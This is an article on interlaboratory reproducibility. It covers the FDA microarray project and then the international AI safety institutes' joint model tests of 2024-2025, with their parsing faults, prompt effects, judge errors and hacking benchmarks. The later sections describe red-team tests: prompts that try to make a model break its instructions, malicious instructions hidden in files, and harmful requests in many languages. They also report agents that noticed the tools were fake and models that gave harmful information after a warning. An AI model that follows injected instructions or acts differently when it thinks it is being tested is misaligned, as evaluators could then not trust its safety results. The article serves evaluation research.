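When researchers ranked genes by fold change, two sites using the same platform shared nearly 90% of the genes on their lists for most platforms, even when the lists had only 20 genes. When they ranked by p-value, the overlap was 20% to 40% for lists of up to 100 genes and approached 90% only after several thousand. Between different platforms, ranking by fold change gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so using different platforms lowered the overlap by about 15 percentage points. The ranking method could make a much larger difference. For the top 100 genes on the Affymetrix and Applied Biosystems platforms, the same readings gave an overlap of 14% when ranked by p-value and 64% when ranked by fold change.

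The laboratories' top-100 lists differ partly because A and B are so different. Of the 12,091 genes, 9,879 had a p-value of one in 100,000 or less on at least one platform, and 3,128 did on all five. If p-values ranked 3,000 real differences in a random order at each laboratory, two laboratories' top-100 lists would share about three genes.

Ranking genes by p-value gives an unstable order, though not quite a random one. Shi and colleagues (2008) calculated the instability for a gene with a true fourfold change, five repeats per sample and typical scatter. In most experiments, the measured fold change would fall between 3.5 and 4.5, but the p-value would fall anywhere between one in 100,000 and three in ten billion, a range of more than 30,000-fold. The p-value varies this much because it depends on scatter estimated from a few readings. Two competent laboratories could therefore rank this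 gene very differently.

Both lists might still consist almost entirely of genes that really differ. Ranking by fold change identifies the genes that changed most, while ranking by p-value identifies those whose change is most certain. These are different measurands, and the second is hard to reproduce with five repeats. The early studies compared lists, so their readers blamed the chips for disagreement that arose largely in the analysis after scanning. Two AI evaluators can similarly disagree about identical model outputs because they parse the answers differently.

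Microarray results still depended on equipment and skill. *Review of the literature examining the correlation among DNA microarray technologies* describes a study in which ten laboratories used three platforms to measure the same RNA. The best laboratories' results agreed well, but the laboratory could affect the results more than the platform did. The MAQC sites followed standardized procedures and were probably closer to the best laboratories than to typical ones.

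### Whether reproducible lists are accurate lists

The project recommended ranking genes by fold change after a lenient p-value cut-off. Many statisticians objected, and some of the most detailed criticism came from inside the FDA, where James Chen, a co-author of the 2005 reanalysis, worked at the same research center as the project's leaders. He and his colleagues argued that overlap measures agreement, not accuracy. When they took the top 100 genes by p-value from two platforms, 86 genes on each list were missing from the other. All of these genes had a fold change of at least 8.5 and a p-value below 10⁻²⁹, so the low overlap did not mean that either list was wrong. Overlap also reaches 100% if researchers select every gene.

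Their most serious objection is that a loose p-value cut-off can yield only false positives when a drug has no effect, which is the starting assumption in tests of safety or efficacy. If a laboratory tests 12,000 genes and accepts any p-value below 0.05, about 600 genes will pass by chance. Ranking them by fold change then gives a top 100 made up entirely of false positives. A cut-off that allows for the number of tests, about four in a million, would leave the list empty at least 95% of the time. Comparing samples A and B could not reveal this weakness, because thousands of genes really did differ between them.

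The project's researchers replied with simulations in which they knew the right answers. In data modeled on A and B, ranking by p-value alone gave an overlap of at most about 10% for lists of 500 genes, while ranking by fold change gave 75% or more unless the repeats varied very widely. When only 50 genes changed more than twofold, ranking by fold change alone produced many false positives, but adding a p-value cut-off reduced them to the level of p-value ranking. The cut-offs that worked best overall were 0.001 and 0.0001, much stricter than 0.05. With a useless drug, they would still let through about twelve genes and one gene respectively, instead of 600. All the simulated data sets contained real differences, so the simulations did not test Chen's case directly.

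The comparison with TaqMan is better evidence that the project had not traded accuracy for agreement. For genes that both methods could detect, lists ranked by fold change agreed 80% to 85% with TaqMan's, and lists ranked by p-value did markedly worse, especially short ones. But the researchers ranked the TaqMan results by fold change too, so the match confirms that the chips measured large changes correctly, not that the largest changes are the ones a biologist needs. Shi and colleagues (2008) acknowledge that small changes may be important.

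The choice of rule therefore depends on the use. A biologist who plans to check a few hundred genes individually can tolerate some false positives and would benefit from a list that another laboratory could reproduce. A regulator deciding whether a drug has any effect needs strict control of false positives. People on both sides of the dispute also had commercial interests. Liang disclosed in *MAQC papers over the cracks* (2007) that he had cofounded a company whose products compete with microarrays, and the project's authors included employees of several microarray manufacturers.

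Critics also thought the samples were too easy. *Evaluating methods for ranking differentially expressed genes* calls the comparison of cell lines with brain tissue unrealistic for practical research. For C and D, which can differ by no more than a factor of three, the overlap was much lower under every rule, though fold change still did better. *Investigation of reproducibility of differentially expressed genes in DNA microarrays* (Fan, Shi and colleagues, 2009) reports that fold change also did better in the project's rat toxicology study, a more realistic test. Perkel, in *Six Things You Won't Find in the MAQC*, quotes Marc Salit of NIST, a consultant to the project, as saying that the project was defining "a ceiling for how well things should perform".

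### What the FDA did next

The project set no pass mark for laboratories. But its reference RNA samples became standard material for proficiency testing, as Xu and colleagues report. Its results also helped the FDA write a companion to its guidance for companies that submit genomic data, and the agency had released a draft of the companion for comment by 2007.

In the second phase of MAQC, 36 teams worked on the same six large data sets and built more than 30,000 models to predict clinical and toxicological outcomes from gene activity. The organizers then tested the models on data the teams had not seen. Teams that had carefully tested their models on held-out parts of their own data had good estimates of how well the models would do.

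The third phase covered RNA sequencing, a newer technology that reads and counts fragments of RNA. It involved more than 180 participants from 73 organizations. Eleven laboratories sequenced the same reference samples, including A and B. Manufacturers prepared some of the material and sent it to every site so that the organizers could separate differences in preparation from differences in sequencing.

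When two laboratories sequenced the same sample on the same platform, statistical tests found apparent differences in as many as 10,000 genes, though there should have been none. When each laboratory instead compared two samples and the organizers compared the resulting lists of differing genes, the lists agreed well, as they had for microarrays.

The organizers also tried 278 combinations of analysis software and settings on the sequencing data. Choices at several steps jointly affected the estimates of gene activity and the accuracy of predictions based on them. In 2016 the FDA was planning another project, on DNA sequencing, to develop objective criteria for data quality that its reviewers could apply.

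## The 2024 pilot: three safety institutes score one model

The first joint test by government AI institutes was much smaller than the FDA's microarray project. In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested the same model on some of the same benchmarks. Their technical staff met weekly to coordinate, and they wanted findings to discuss at the Network's first meeting, which opened in San Francisco on 20 November. The U.S. Department of Commerce called the test the Network's "first-ever joint testing exercise" and a pilot for broader exercises, which followed in 2025.

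The comparison sample was Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had released it for anyone to download a few months earlier, so the institutes did not have to negotiate access. They picked three public benchmarks, GSM8K (school arithmetic), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that the first two were "likely saturated", meaning that good models already scored close to the maximum. The institutes accepted this because they were studying how to run a test together. The model and benchmarks are now old, and the scores are not evidence about current models, but the faults that the institutes found can occur with any model.

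### Three scores for school arithmetic

The GSM8K test set contains 1,319 word problems, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K*. In one of them, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18 a day.

All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples before each task and had it reason step by step before answering. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples. A task counted as solved if the model's final number exactly matched the answer key.

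| Institute | First score (%) | Final score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 94.8 ± 0.6 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |

The first scores span 6.5 points. Meta's own figure for the model, also with eight examples, was 96.8%.

The institutes then shared their code and output logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how each harness parsed the answers and to the limits on output length. After debugging, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, which reduced the range to 1.6 points.

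If Singapore ran the whole test set, the correction cut the number of failures from about 133 to 50, so the evaluation rather than the model caused more than 60% of the failures in its first score.

### How a right answer scores zero

The institutes did not publish the outputs that went wrong, but the problem about Janet's ducks illustrates the two kinds of fault. Suppose the model's full solution would say that 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs are left, that 9 × 2 = 18, and that the answer is $18. If the token limit stops the model just after the first 9, a parser that takes the last number in the text will record 9, and a parser that searches for an answer marker will find nothing. The task scores zero either way, although the model had only one multiplication left to do.

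The other fault occurs when the model finishes its answer in a format the parser doesn't expect. UK AISI's *Scorers* describes several parsing rules in *Inspect*, the institute's harness. One strips currency symbols and thousands separators before comparing numbers. Another extracts whatever matches a fixed pattern and marks the answer incorrect if nothing does. An evaluator who looks only at the final percentage can't distinguish these parsing failures from bad arithmetic.

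Some models repeat themselves until they reach any limit, so a cut-off answer is not always the evaluator's fault. In sorting failed GSM8K tasks, *GEMS* (2026) accordingly counts an output that reached a limit of 8,000 tokens as an error, just like a wrong calculation, but counts a correct answer that the parser missed as correct. Another evaluator could reasonably raise the limit and try again.

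The best documented example of a parsing fault comes from *vSkipper* (2026), a study of running models faster by skipping some layers. It compares an original model with an altered one on GSM8K, using a common harness with two parsers. The strict parser requires a marker followed directly by a number, so it rejects "$21". The flexible parser takes the last number in the output, so it recorded 95 when the altered model added a line such as "Confidence: 95%" after its answer, as it sometimes did.

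| | Strict parser could not read | Flexible parser misread |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 271 of 1,319 | 0 |
| Altered model | 121 of 1,319 | 38 |

The altered model scored 5.5 points below the original with the flexible parser but 5.3 points above it with the strict one. When the researchers used the strict parser wherever it worked and the flexible one elsewhere, the altered model scored 3.3 points lower than the original.

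The effect of a parsing fault depends on how each model formats its answers. Unlike a microarray scanner's constant bias, it doesn't cancel in a comparison between models, so it can reverse a ranking. Token limits can have the same effect. On a set of hard science tasks, *ATLAS* (2025) found that OpenAI's o4-mini never reached the limit, while the company's o3 did in 1.58% of cases. Evaluators therefore need to check a harness on each model they test.

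An error the size of Singapore's is not unusual. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) graded 36 models' answers on 15 benchmarks, both with fixed patterns and with an LLM judge that agreed with human graders 97.5% of the time. On GSM8K, the two methods disagreed about 5.6% of answers. Llama 3 70B, a smaller relative of the pilot's model, scored 30.4 points lower on mathematics benchmarks when graded with patterns, and 29 of those points came from answers that the pattern could not extract.

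Harnesses also have different defaults for GSM8K. Inspect Evals' *GSM8K* gives the model ten worked examples and tells it to end with a line that begins "ANSWER:". EvalScope, another harness, gives four and expects the answer inside LaTeX's `\boxed{}` command. In tanliboy's Hugging Face discussion *GSM8K Evaluation Result*, a user and someone from Meta tried to reproduce Meta's score of 84.5% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, using the same harness for all their runs.

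| Settings | Strict parser (%) | Flexible parser (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 examples, plain text | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| 8 examples, plain text | 76.7 | 77.8 |
| 5 examples, laid out as a chat | 79.7 | 82.3 |
| 8 examples, chat, Meta's style of prompt | 85.1 | 85.4 |

The first row alone makes it look as if Meta had exaggerated by up to nine points. The pilot's institutes avoided much of this variation by agreeing to use eight examples and step-by-step reasoning.

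### Whether the UK and US scores agree

After the correction, the largest remaining gap is the 1.6 points between the UK and the US. Whether it is surprising depends on what the institutes meant by "±", which they do not explain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual formula for the standard error of a score s on n tasks:

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

For 1,319 tasks, this gives 0.61 points for a score of 94.8% and 0.51 for 96.4%. Both match the published figures after rounding, so "±" almost certainly means one standard error. Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), instead reports 95% confidence intervals, which are nearly twice as wide.

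On that reading, the zeta formula that calibration laboratories use gives 1.6 / √(0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.0, right at the boundary between satisfactory and questionable. If "±" were a range of 95%, the zeta score would be about 4. (Singapore's first score has no "±", but the formula gives 0.83, so its zeta score against the US was −6.7.)

Even with the right standard errors, zeta is the wrong test here. The institutes all used the same public test set, so part of the sampling error cancels when their scores are compared. Miller recommends comparing two models task by task for this reason, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same point about two models tested on the same questions. Task-by-task comparison works equally well for two evaluators of one model.

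The UK's score corresponds to about 69 failed tasks and the US's to about 48. What matters is how many tasks only one of the two institutes recorded as solved. If b tasks were solved only in the US run and c only in the UK run, then the difference in standard errors is approximately

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The difference b − c has to be 21, but b + c depends on how many failures the two runs shared.

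| Tasks failed in both runs | Solved only in US run | Solved only in UK run | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 48 | 1.9 |
| 24 | 45 | 24 | 2.5 |
| 48 | 21 | 0 | 4.6 |

The model probably fails many of the same tasks in both runs, so the true figure is likely to be well above 2. The gap is probably real, even though the 95% ranges around the two scores overlap. The published totals don't show which tasks each run failed, but the institutes could use their logs to settle whether the gap is real.

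The worked examples are one possible cause. The US and Singapore used the same eight, and their final scores differ by only 0.2 points, or about three tasks. The UK apparently used others, and its score is 1.4 points below Singapore's. The institutes may also have used different harnesses, since the exercise used two: Singapore's Moonshot and the UK's Inspect, according to slides by Korea AISI, South Korea's institute. Differences in hosting are another possible cause.

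The differences in scores could also be due to chance. None of the institutes reported running GSM8K twice under identical conditions, so the variation between one institute's repeat runs is unknown. If each had run it twice, they could have separated repeatability from between-laboratory variance, as the five laboratories that measured fat in breakfast cereal did.

### Did the institutes converge?

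The three institutes' scores started 6.5 points apart. After the institutes talked to each other and debugged, they reported "updated, aligned results" that were 1.6 points apart. This convergence shows what cooperation can achieve, but it gives the wrong idea of how much evaluators differ.

Singapore corrected its score after seeing the others, which the rules of key comparisons and proficiency tests are meant to prevent. Its staff knew their score was 5 to 6.5 points below the other two and about 7 below Meta's published figure, so they knew to look for errors that had lowered it. They would presumably have kept searching if the first bug fix had brought the score to 93%, but at 96.2% they had little reason to. Ending the search when the results agree tends to produce agreement, whether or not other errors remain.

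The correction was probably justified, because the institutes found specific causes by reading the outputs. A correct answer with a stray symbol should count as correct under any sensible definition of the measurand, so 96.2% is very likely nearer the truth than 89.9%. It is less clear whether the other two scores were checked as closely. A lenient parser can mark wrong answers as correct, for example when an intermediate number in a cut-off output happens to match the key. This error raises the score, and evaluators have little reason to look for it when the score is close to the developer's. The institutes did review transcripts jointly, but the published table marks only Singapore's figure as updated.

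Only the first figures are therefore independent measurements. Their standard deviation is 3.4 points, compared with 0.9 for the final figures. A regulator who receives a report from only one institute is in effect reading a first figure, because there is no second institute's result to expose the fault.

Even the standard deviation of 3.4 points is a very rough estimate. If the results are normally distributed, three of them give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 to 21 points. The first figures also weren't entirely independent, since the teams met weekly and two of them shared their examples. Separate preparation might have produced a wider spread. But this was a first attempt that took about two months, and evaluators with mature harnesses might agree more closely.

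The saturated benchmark also limits what the figure can show. When a model solves about 96% of tasks, a clever prompt can barely raise its score, so evaluators' scores differ mainly because some lose right answers. The reading benchmark left more room for scores to rise.

### SQuAD 2.0, where the prompts differed on purpose

In SQuAD 2.0, the model reads a passage and answers questions about it, some of which have no answer in the passage. The institutes used it to test whether the model invents answers to those questions. They followed the same broad strategy but deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much the choice of prompt mattered.

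| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Prescriptive | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The US team also spent extra time improving its prompts for this benchmark. Its score was 9.4 points above the UK's, which is about 19 standard errors by the zeta formula. The published errors may be too small, because SQuAD has several questions about each passage and a model that misunderstands a passage may miss all of them. Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error on a similar benchmark. Even if the errors were tripled here, the gap would be more than six standard errors.

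The score is an F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the answer key. Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the key, recall is the share of the key's words that appear in the model's answer, and F1 is their harmonic mean. If the key is "1907" and the model answers "It opened in 1907", recall is 1 and precision is 0.25, so the answer is correct but its F1 is only 2 × 0.25 × 1 / 1.25 = 0.4.

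A prompt that gets the model to answer as briefly as possible could therefore raise the score without changing comprehension. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found this kind of scoring unreliable for SQuAD. Their word-overlap measure, which is similar to F1, agreed with the LLM judge on only 72.3% of answers, and much of the disagreement came from answers that were correct but wordy. Shorter answers may explain some of the American advantage, but the institutes' report does not include the prompts, so it is impossible to say how much.

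The scores also can't show whether the step-by-step reasoning or the instructions helped more, because the US changed both at once. To separate the two effects, one institute would have had to run all four combinations. The gap between Singapore and the UK is harder to attribute to deliberate experimentation. Their scores were 4.2 points apart, even though both would have described their approach as basic instructions without step-by-step reasoning. One of their prompts included four worked examples, and the other included none.

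The American and British figures are best understood as measurements of different quantities. The UK estimated how well the model does when someone simply asks it, and the US estimated how well it does after an expert has worked on the prompt. The laboratories that reported two chemical forms of one substance were in a similar position. A company that plans to use plain prompts would want the lower, British figure. Someone worried about the most the model can do would want the higher, American one, but would have to treat it as a minimum, because more work on the prompt might have raised it.

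A model's reading ability has no value independent of the prompt, so it can't be the measurand, with prompts as more or less biased methods of measuring it. Tap water, by contrast, contains a certain amount of lead whichever method the chemist picks. The nearest equivalent for a model is the best score that any prompt could produce. Nobody can measure that directly, and an evaluator's score is only a lower bound on it.

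The institutes concluded that the right amount of prompt engineering depends on the purpose of the test, and they did not declare any of the three scores correct. They suggested reporting a distribution of scores across different prompting strategies, which would show how sensitive a result is to the prompt. The width of that distribution would depend on which prompts the evaluators tried, so two institutes could publish different distributions for the same model.

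### A multilingual test by one institute, and the lessons drawn

Only the US ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with less training text, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) welcomed a "first-of-its-kind multilingual model evaluation", but results from one evaluator can't show how evaluators differ. The US team also gave its worked examples of reasoning in English for every language, which may have affected the scores in other languages. Network members suggested working with native speakers and writing the examples in each language.

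Translation can also cause parsing errors. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found that, on a multilingual version of GSM8K, a public parser treated every full stop as a decimal point, so it would read the German "1.000" (one thousand) as 1.

For later exercises, the institutes recommended that participants clarify their methods before testing. They mentioned pre-registration, in which each participant writes down its plan before seeing any results, and an agreement on how to report negative results. The protocol of a key comparison has the same purpose. On SQuAD, pre-registration would have required each institute to state its measurand. It would have helped less on GSM8K, because registering a parser in advance doesn't remove its bugs, and Singapore would still have got 89.9%. A rule about corrections would have helped more. For example, the institutes might have locked their first scores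 before anyone shared results, and reported any later change next to the original with the reason for it. They did publish Singapore's first score beside the corrected one, and outsiders could not estimate the original spread without it.

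## Joint tests across languages and with AI agents, 2025

The Network ran two much larger exercises in 2025. Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part in both. The United States did not, although it had tested a model alongside Singapore and the UK in 2024. The members moved from testing school arithmetic to harder tests, such as whether a model refuses to help with a crime when asked in Telugu and whether it can break into a computer.

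Outsiders can learn little from either exercise about how much the institutes' results would differ, because the participants divided the work. For most of the tests, Singapore ran the models, while other institutes translated the tasks and graded the outputs. For the rest, three institutes tested the same models, but each changed different settings.

### Ten languages, run from Singapore

The second exercise, which ended in February 2025, tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). The full report came out in June 2025 and appeared again as a paper, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026).

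The comparison samples were Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, which anyone can download. Vij and colleagues call them Model A and Model B in the results and don't say which is which. They say both have 20 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which fits Gemma but is far too small for Mistral Large. An outside laboratory that wanted to repeat the tests would first have to find out exactly which models the institutes used.

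The full set had 699 tasks. In 251 of them, the prompt was designed to trick the model into breaking its instructions, such as an instruction to keep a password secret. The rest covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages, though some languages got only part of the set. Canada's Cantonese version, for example, had 148 tasks.

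Singapore ran all the tests on its own harness, Moonshot. An LLM judge, different from the two models under test, marked each response as acceptable or unacceptable and noted whether the model had refused. Annotators who knew the language then graded the same responses, and their verdict overrode the judge's where the two differed. On average, 85.1% of Model A's responses and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Every language scored within about 10 to 15 points of English.

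Comparisons between languages also partly reflect differences between graders, since Kenya graded the Kiswahili responses, Korea the Korean ones, and Canada the Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu ones. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to differences in what the model wrote, so differences between graders could explain up to a fifth. In one case, the model gave similar answers in English and French about how someone might disable copyright enforcement. The English annotator thought the answer was too vague to act on, and the French annotator disagreed.

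Graders can disagree about what a task measures. The Canadian annotator judged Cantonese responses by Canadian law, under which the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired in 2016. A task meant to tempt the model into infringing that copyright therefore could not test for infringement. In Korea, four reviewers often disagreed with one another, and reviewers sometimes changed their verdicts when they graded the same response again.

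### The rerun in Japan and Australia

Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tasks themselves, using Singapore's settings but slightly different hosting, to find out how much the hosting mattered. This was the closest the second exercise came to an interlaboratory comparison, because a second institute carried out the whole procedure on the same model.

Vij and colleagues do not compare the results directly, but Japan's section of the report includes a figure that may come from its own run. Attacks in Japanese succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time, so the model handled about 36% of them acceptably. The main text gives roughly 50% for the worse model in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. The gap of about 14 points could come from the hosting, but Japan's figure may rest on the LLM judge's verdicts while the main text uses human ones, and the 50% is a rounded figure covering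 three languages. Separating these explanations would require the underlying scores.

Singapore also ran the English tests three times and the Japanese tests twice. It found the runs consistent enough to use a single run for everything else, but the report does not include the figures. Those figures would have shown the repeatability, which is needed to judge whether the Japanese and Australian reruns differed from Singapore's by more than chance.

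### What a disagreement rate hides

The LLM judge and the annotators disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%), followed by Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In the other four languages they disagreed in 5% of cases or fewer. The usual cause was a response that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. The judge often accepted such responses.

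These percentages depend on what the institutes counted. France reports that its annotators and the judge agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, but disagreed about refusals in 8% of cases on two of the three sets of tasks. France's 8.3% in the main text may therefore mostly reflect disagreements about refusals, which matter much less to someone worried about harmful answers.

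Japan published a full breakdown for 400 of the Japanese tasks, from which one can calculate how many harmful answers the judge missed.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses the annotators found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of those, responses the judge also found unacceptable | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable according to the annotators | 79.8% | 92.5% |
| Acceptable according to the judge | 89.8% | 97.3% |

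For Model 2, the judge disagreed with the annotators about acceptability in fewer than 5% of cases, but it missed 19 of the 30 unacceptable responses. Because Model 2 seldom gave an unacceptable response, a judge that approved everything would have disagreed in only 7.5% of cases. The share of unacceptable responses that the judge catches is therefore more informative than its overall rate of disagreement.

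The judge also narrowed the difference between the models' scores from 12.8 points to 7.5. It never rejected a response that the annotators had accepted, so all its errors favored the models. They favored both models, especially the worse one.

Japan's annotators could see the judge's verdict and the model's name while they graded. People who see an answer before giving their own tend to move towards it, so the true rate of disagreement may be higher. Japan recommended hiding this information in future, and the Network kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet in the next exercise.

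### Agents in nine languages

The Network ran its third exercise in mid-2025, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls it the largest so far. This time the members tested models acting as agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on hacking. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports both strands in full.

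Singapore's strand used 156 tasks in each of nine languages and 132 simulated tools for actions such as sending money, reading files and posting messages. Singapore ran each task once with each of two agents, a larger closed model (Model A) and a smaller open one (Model B). Two LLM judges graded the results, and annotators at the participating institutes graded them again. With 156 tasks per language, one task changes a score by 0.64 percentage points, so small differences between languages mean little.

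The tasks fell into three kinds. In 93 of them, the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed if it refused. In 38, the user's request was harmless but a file or web page contained a malicious instruction, and the agent passed if it did not follow that instruction. In the other 25, the request was harmless but vague or risky, and the agent passed if it finished the job safely or asked for clarification. Refusing a harmless request counted as a failure. France's institute warned that a single pass rate for such a mixture is extremely difficult to interpret.

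Model A's overall pass rate ranged from about 33% to 57% depending on the language, and Model B's from about 14% to 35%. The models passed some tests because they were incompetent. When a file contained a malicious instruction, Model B looked safer in Farsi than in English. Canada's annotators suspect that it was just worse at following instructions in Farsi, since the tools failed far more often in that language. If so, a more capable version would score worse on safety.

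Some agents also recognized that the tools were fake. In English this happened at least twice with Model A and five times with Model B. In one case, the agent created a false identity as asked, then advised the user to handle such simulations responsibly. Laboratory staff who recognize a proficiency sample take more care with it, but an agent that thinks nothing is real may take less care, so the tests could overstate how often it would do harm.

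### Where the judges went wrong

In 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, Judge C, a large closed model, disagreed with the annotators about whether an agent had passed. Judge D, a smaller open model, disagreed in 23% to 41%. Averaged over languages, the rates were about 23% for Judge C and 28% for Judge D, according to UK AISI.

Some of the institutes' own sections of the report give much higher figures. Australia found that Judge D disagreed with its Mandarin annotators on 45% of fraud tasks and 65% of leak tasks, and Singapore's figures for Hindi were 44% and 52%. Both pairs average well above the stated maximum of 41%. The main text leaves out outputs that annotators could not classify, whereas Australia mentions such cases as a source of disagreement, so the institutes probably calculated disagreement differently.

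Japan's section shows how misleading a judge's overall score can be. The table gives the number of English tasks each agent passed according to Japan's annotators and according to one of the judges, calculated from Japan's percentages.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Model A, annotators | Model A, judge | Model B, annotators | Model B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93 | 46 | 61 | 31 | 49 |
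| Hidden malicious instruction | 38 | 25 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Harmless but risky request | 25 | 17 | 17 | 7 | 18 |
| Total | 156 | 88 | 88 | 41 | 72 |

The judge and the annotators each passed Model A on 88 of the 156 tasks (56%). But the judge passed it on 15 more harmful requests and 15 fewer tasks with hidden instructions than the annotators did, so they must have disagreed on at least 30 tasks, which the totals alone would not have shown.

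The judge gave Model B a total of 72, while the annotators gave it 41. The judge's scores therefore separated the two models by 10 points, compared with 30 for the annotators' scores. Kenya found that a judge's bias also varied by model in Kiswahili, where Judge D disagreed with annotators on 22% of fraud tasks for Model A and 53% for Model B. Because the bias varies by model, as the parsing faults did, an organizer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

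### Several graders for one run

Singapore annotated the English outputs first, and Australia, Japan and Korea checked its work. The English pass rates should be the same across the report's sections, because they describe a single run of each model. The table compares them. The figures for Australia and Japan come from adding up their results for each kind of task.

| Section of the report | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
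|---|---|---|
| Australia | 57.1 | 24.4 |
| Canada | 57.1 | 24.4 |
| France | 60 | 24 |
| Korea | 59.5 | 24.0 |
| Japan | 56.4 | 26.3 |

Model A's score differs by up to 3.6 points although nobody reran the model. Part of the difference comes from how the scores were calculated. France's results for individual kinds of task match Australia's wherever France reports them, so its 60% probably leaves out the outputs that annotators couldn't classify.

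Japan's row seems to be a separate set of verdicts, since its table lists its own staff as the annotators. Its totals are within two points of Australia's for both models. The two sets differ most on the 25 harmless but risky requests, where Japan passed Model B on seven and Australia on three. Australia attributes its low figure mainly to tool failures and names four tasks as examples. The gap would be explained if Japan's annotators passed those four, but the report does not list the verdicts for individual tasks.

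These two rows are the only place in either report where one can compare two institutes' results on what appears to be the same material. They suggest a standard deviation of about one point between institutes. The estimate is weak because it rests on two models, and because the Japanese annotators were checking Singapore's labels and may have seen them. It also covers only the effect of grading, not of evaluators' other choices, since both sets of annotators read outputs from the same harness on the same host.

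### Hacking tasks, one setting at a time

In the hacking strand, the UK's AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models, E and F. They used capture-the-flag benchmarks, in which the agent must find a hidden string of text by exploiting a weakness in a program or breaking a code. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks and Intercode has 79 easier ones. In the baseline, the agent made ten attempts at each task at a temperature of 0.7, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and tools for running Python and system commands. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

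| Setting | What the institutes tried | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values, Model F barely changed |
| Token limit | 2.5 million and 5 million | Almost none |
| Prompt | Extra reasoning instructions, or a worked example | Not significant overall |
| Tools | No Python tool, or no command tool | Not significant overall |

Seah and colleagues estimated these effects with a statistical model that groups tasks by benchmark and shares information between the two AI models. The choice of benchmark had a far larger effect than any setting. In one baseline, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench.

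A setting with no significant effect overall can still lower an individual model's score. The extra reasoning instructions lowered Model E's Intercode score from 67.5% to 62.0%, and the worked example lowered Model F's score from 56.5% to 50.8%. An evaluator who happened to choose one of these prompts would have reported a score more than five points lower for that model.

The temperature result shows how settings can interact. Model F could choose only from the 64 likeliest tokens, and only from those that together made up 95% of the probability, while Model E had no such restriction. A high temperature could therefore add less randomness to Model F's choices. The detailed analysis found that Model E was the sensitive one, with its average score on Intercode falling by 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. The report's summary of findings and UK AISI's web page instead describe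 Model F as the sensitive one, but the detailed analysis is more likely to be right, since several separate passages agree with it.

Token limits mattered little. Model E used all 2.5 million of its tokens on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit gained it almost nothing because it was mostly repeating itself. Model F often stopped long before the limit. The institutes could estimate the effect of lower limits without new runs by counting an existing success only if the agent had used fewer tokens than the lower limit. By this estimate, extra tokens stopped helping before one million.

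When the institutes removed the Python tool, the agents often ran Python through the command tool instead. Token use on Intercode rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. The institutes saw a small drop in scores, but an evaluator with a tighter token limit might have seen a large one.

### Ten attempts and a misnamed file

Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The gain from further attempts does shrink, although it doesn't stop. Model E solved 39 of Intercode's 79 tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. If each of those is roughly a coin flip, the standard error of the average score over n attempts is about

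SE = √(39 × 0.25 / n) / 79

This is 4.0 points for one attempt, 1.8 for five and 1.3 for ten. Going from five attempts to ten therefore improves it by only about half a point, and every attempt costs the same.

Running more attempts does not correct for a faulty task. In one Intercode task, the prompt called a file encrypt.txt when its name was encrypt.py, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail, according to Seah and colleagues. In another, the agents could not download a file they needed, although the institutes could open it in an ordinary browser, and both models failed every attempt. A search for error messages found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13% of Model E's, though some of these attempts might have succeeded with another approach.

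If every evaluator used the same copy of the benchmark, the misnamed file would lower all their scores. The scores would agree, as they do when laboratories share a flawed method, so an interlaboratory comparison could not detect the fault. Such a comparison could detect the download problem, which could make scores differ if some evaluators' test computers have internet access and others' do not.

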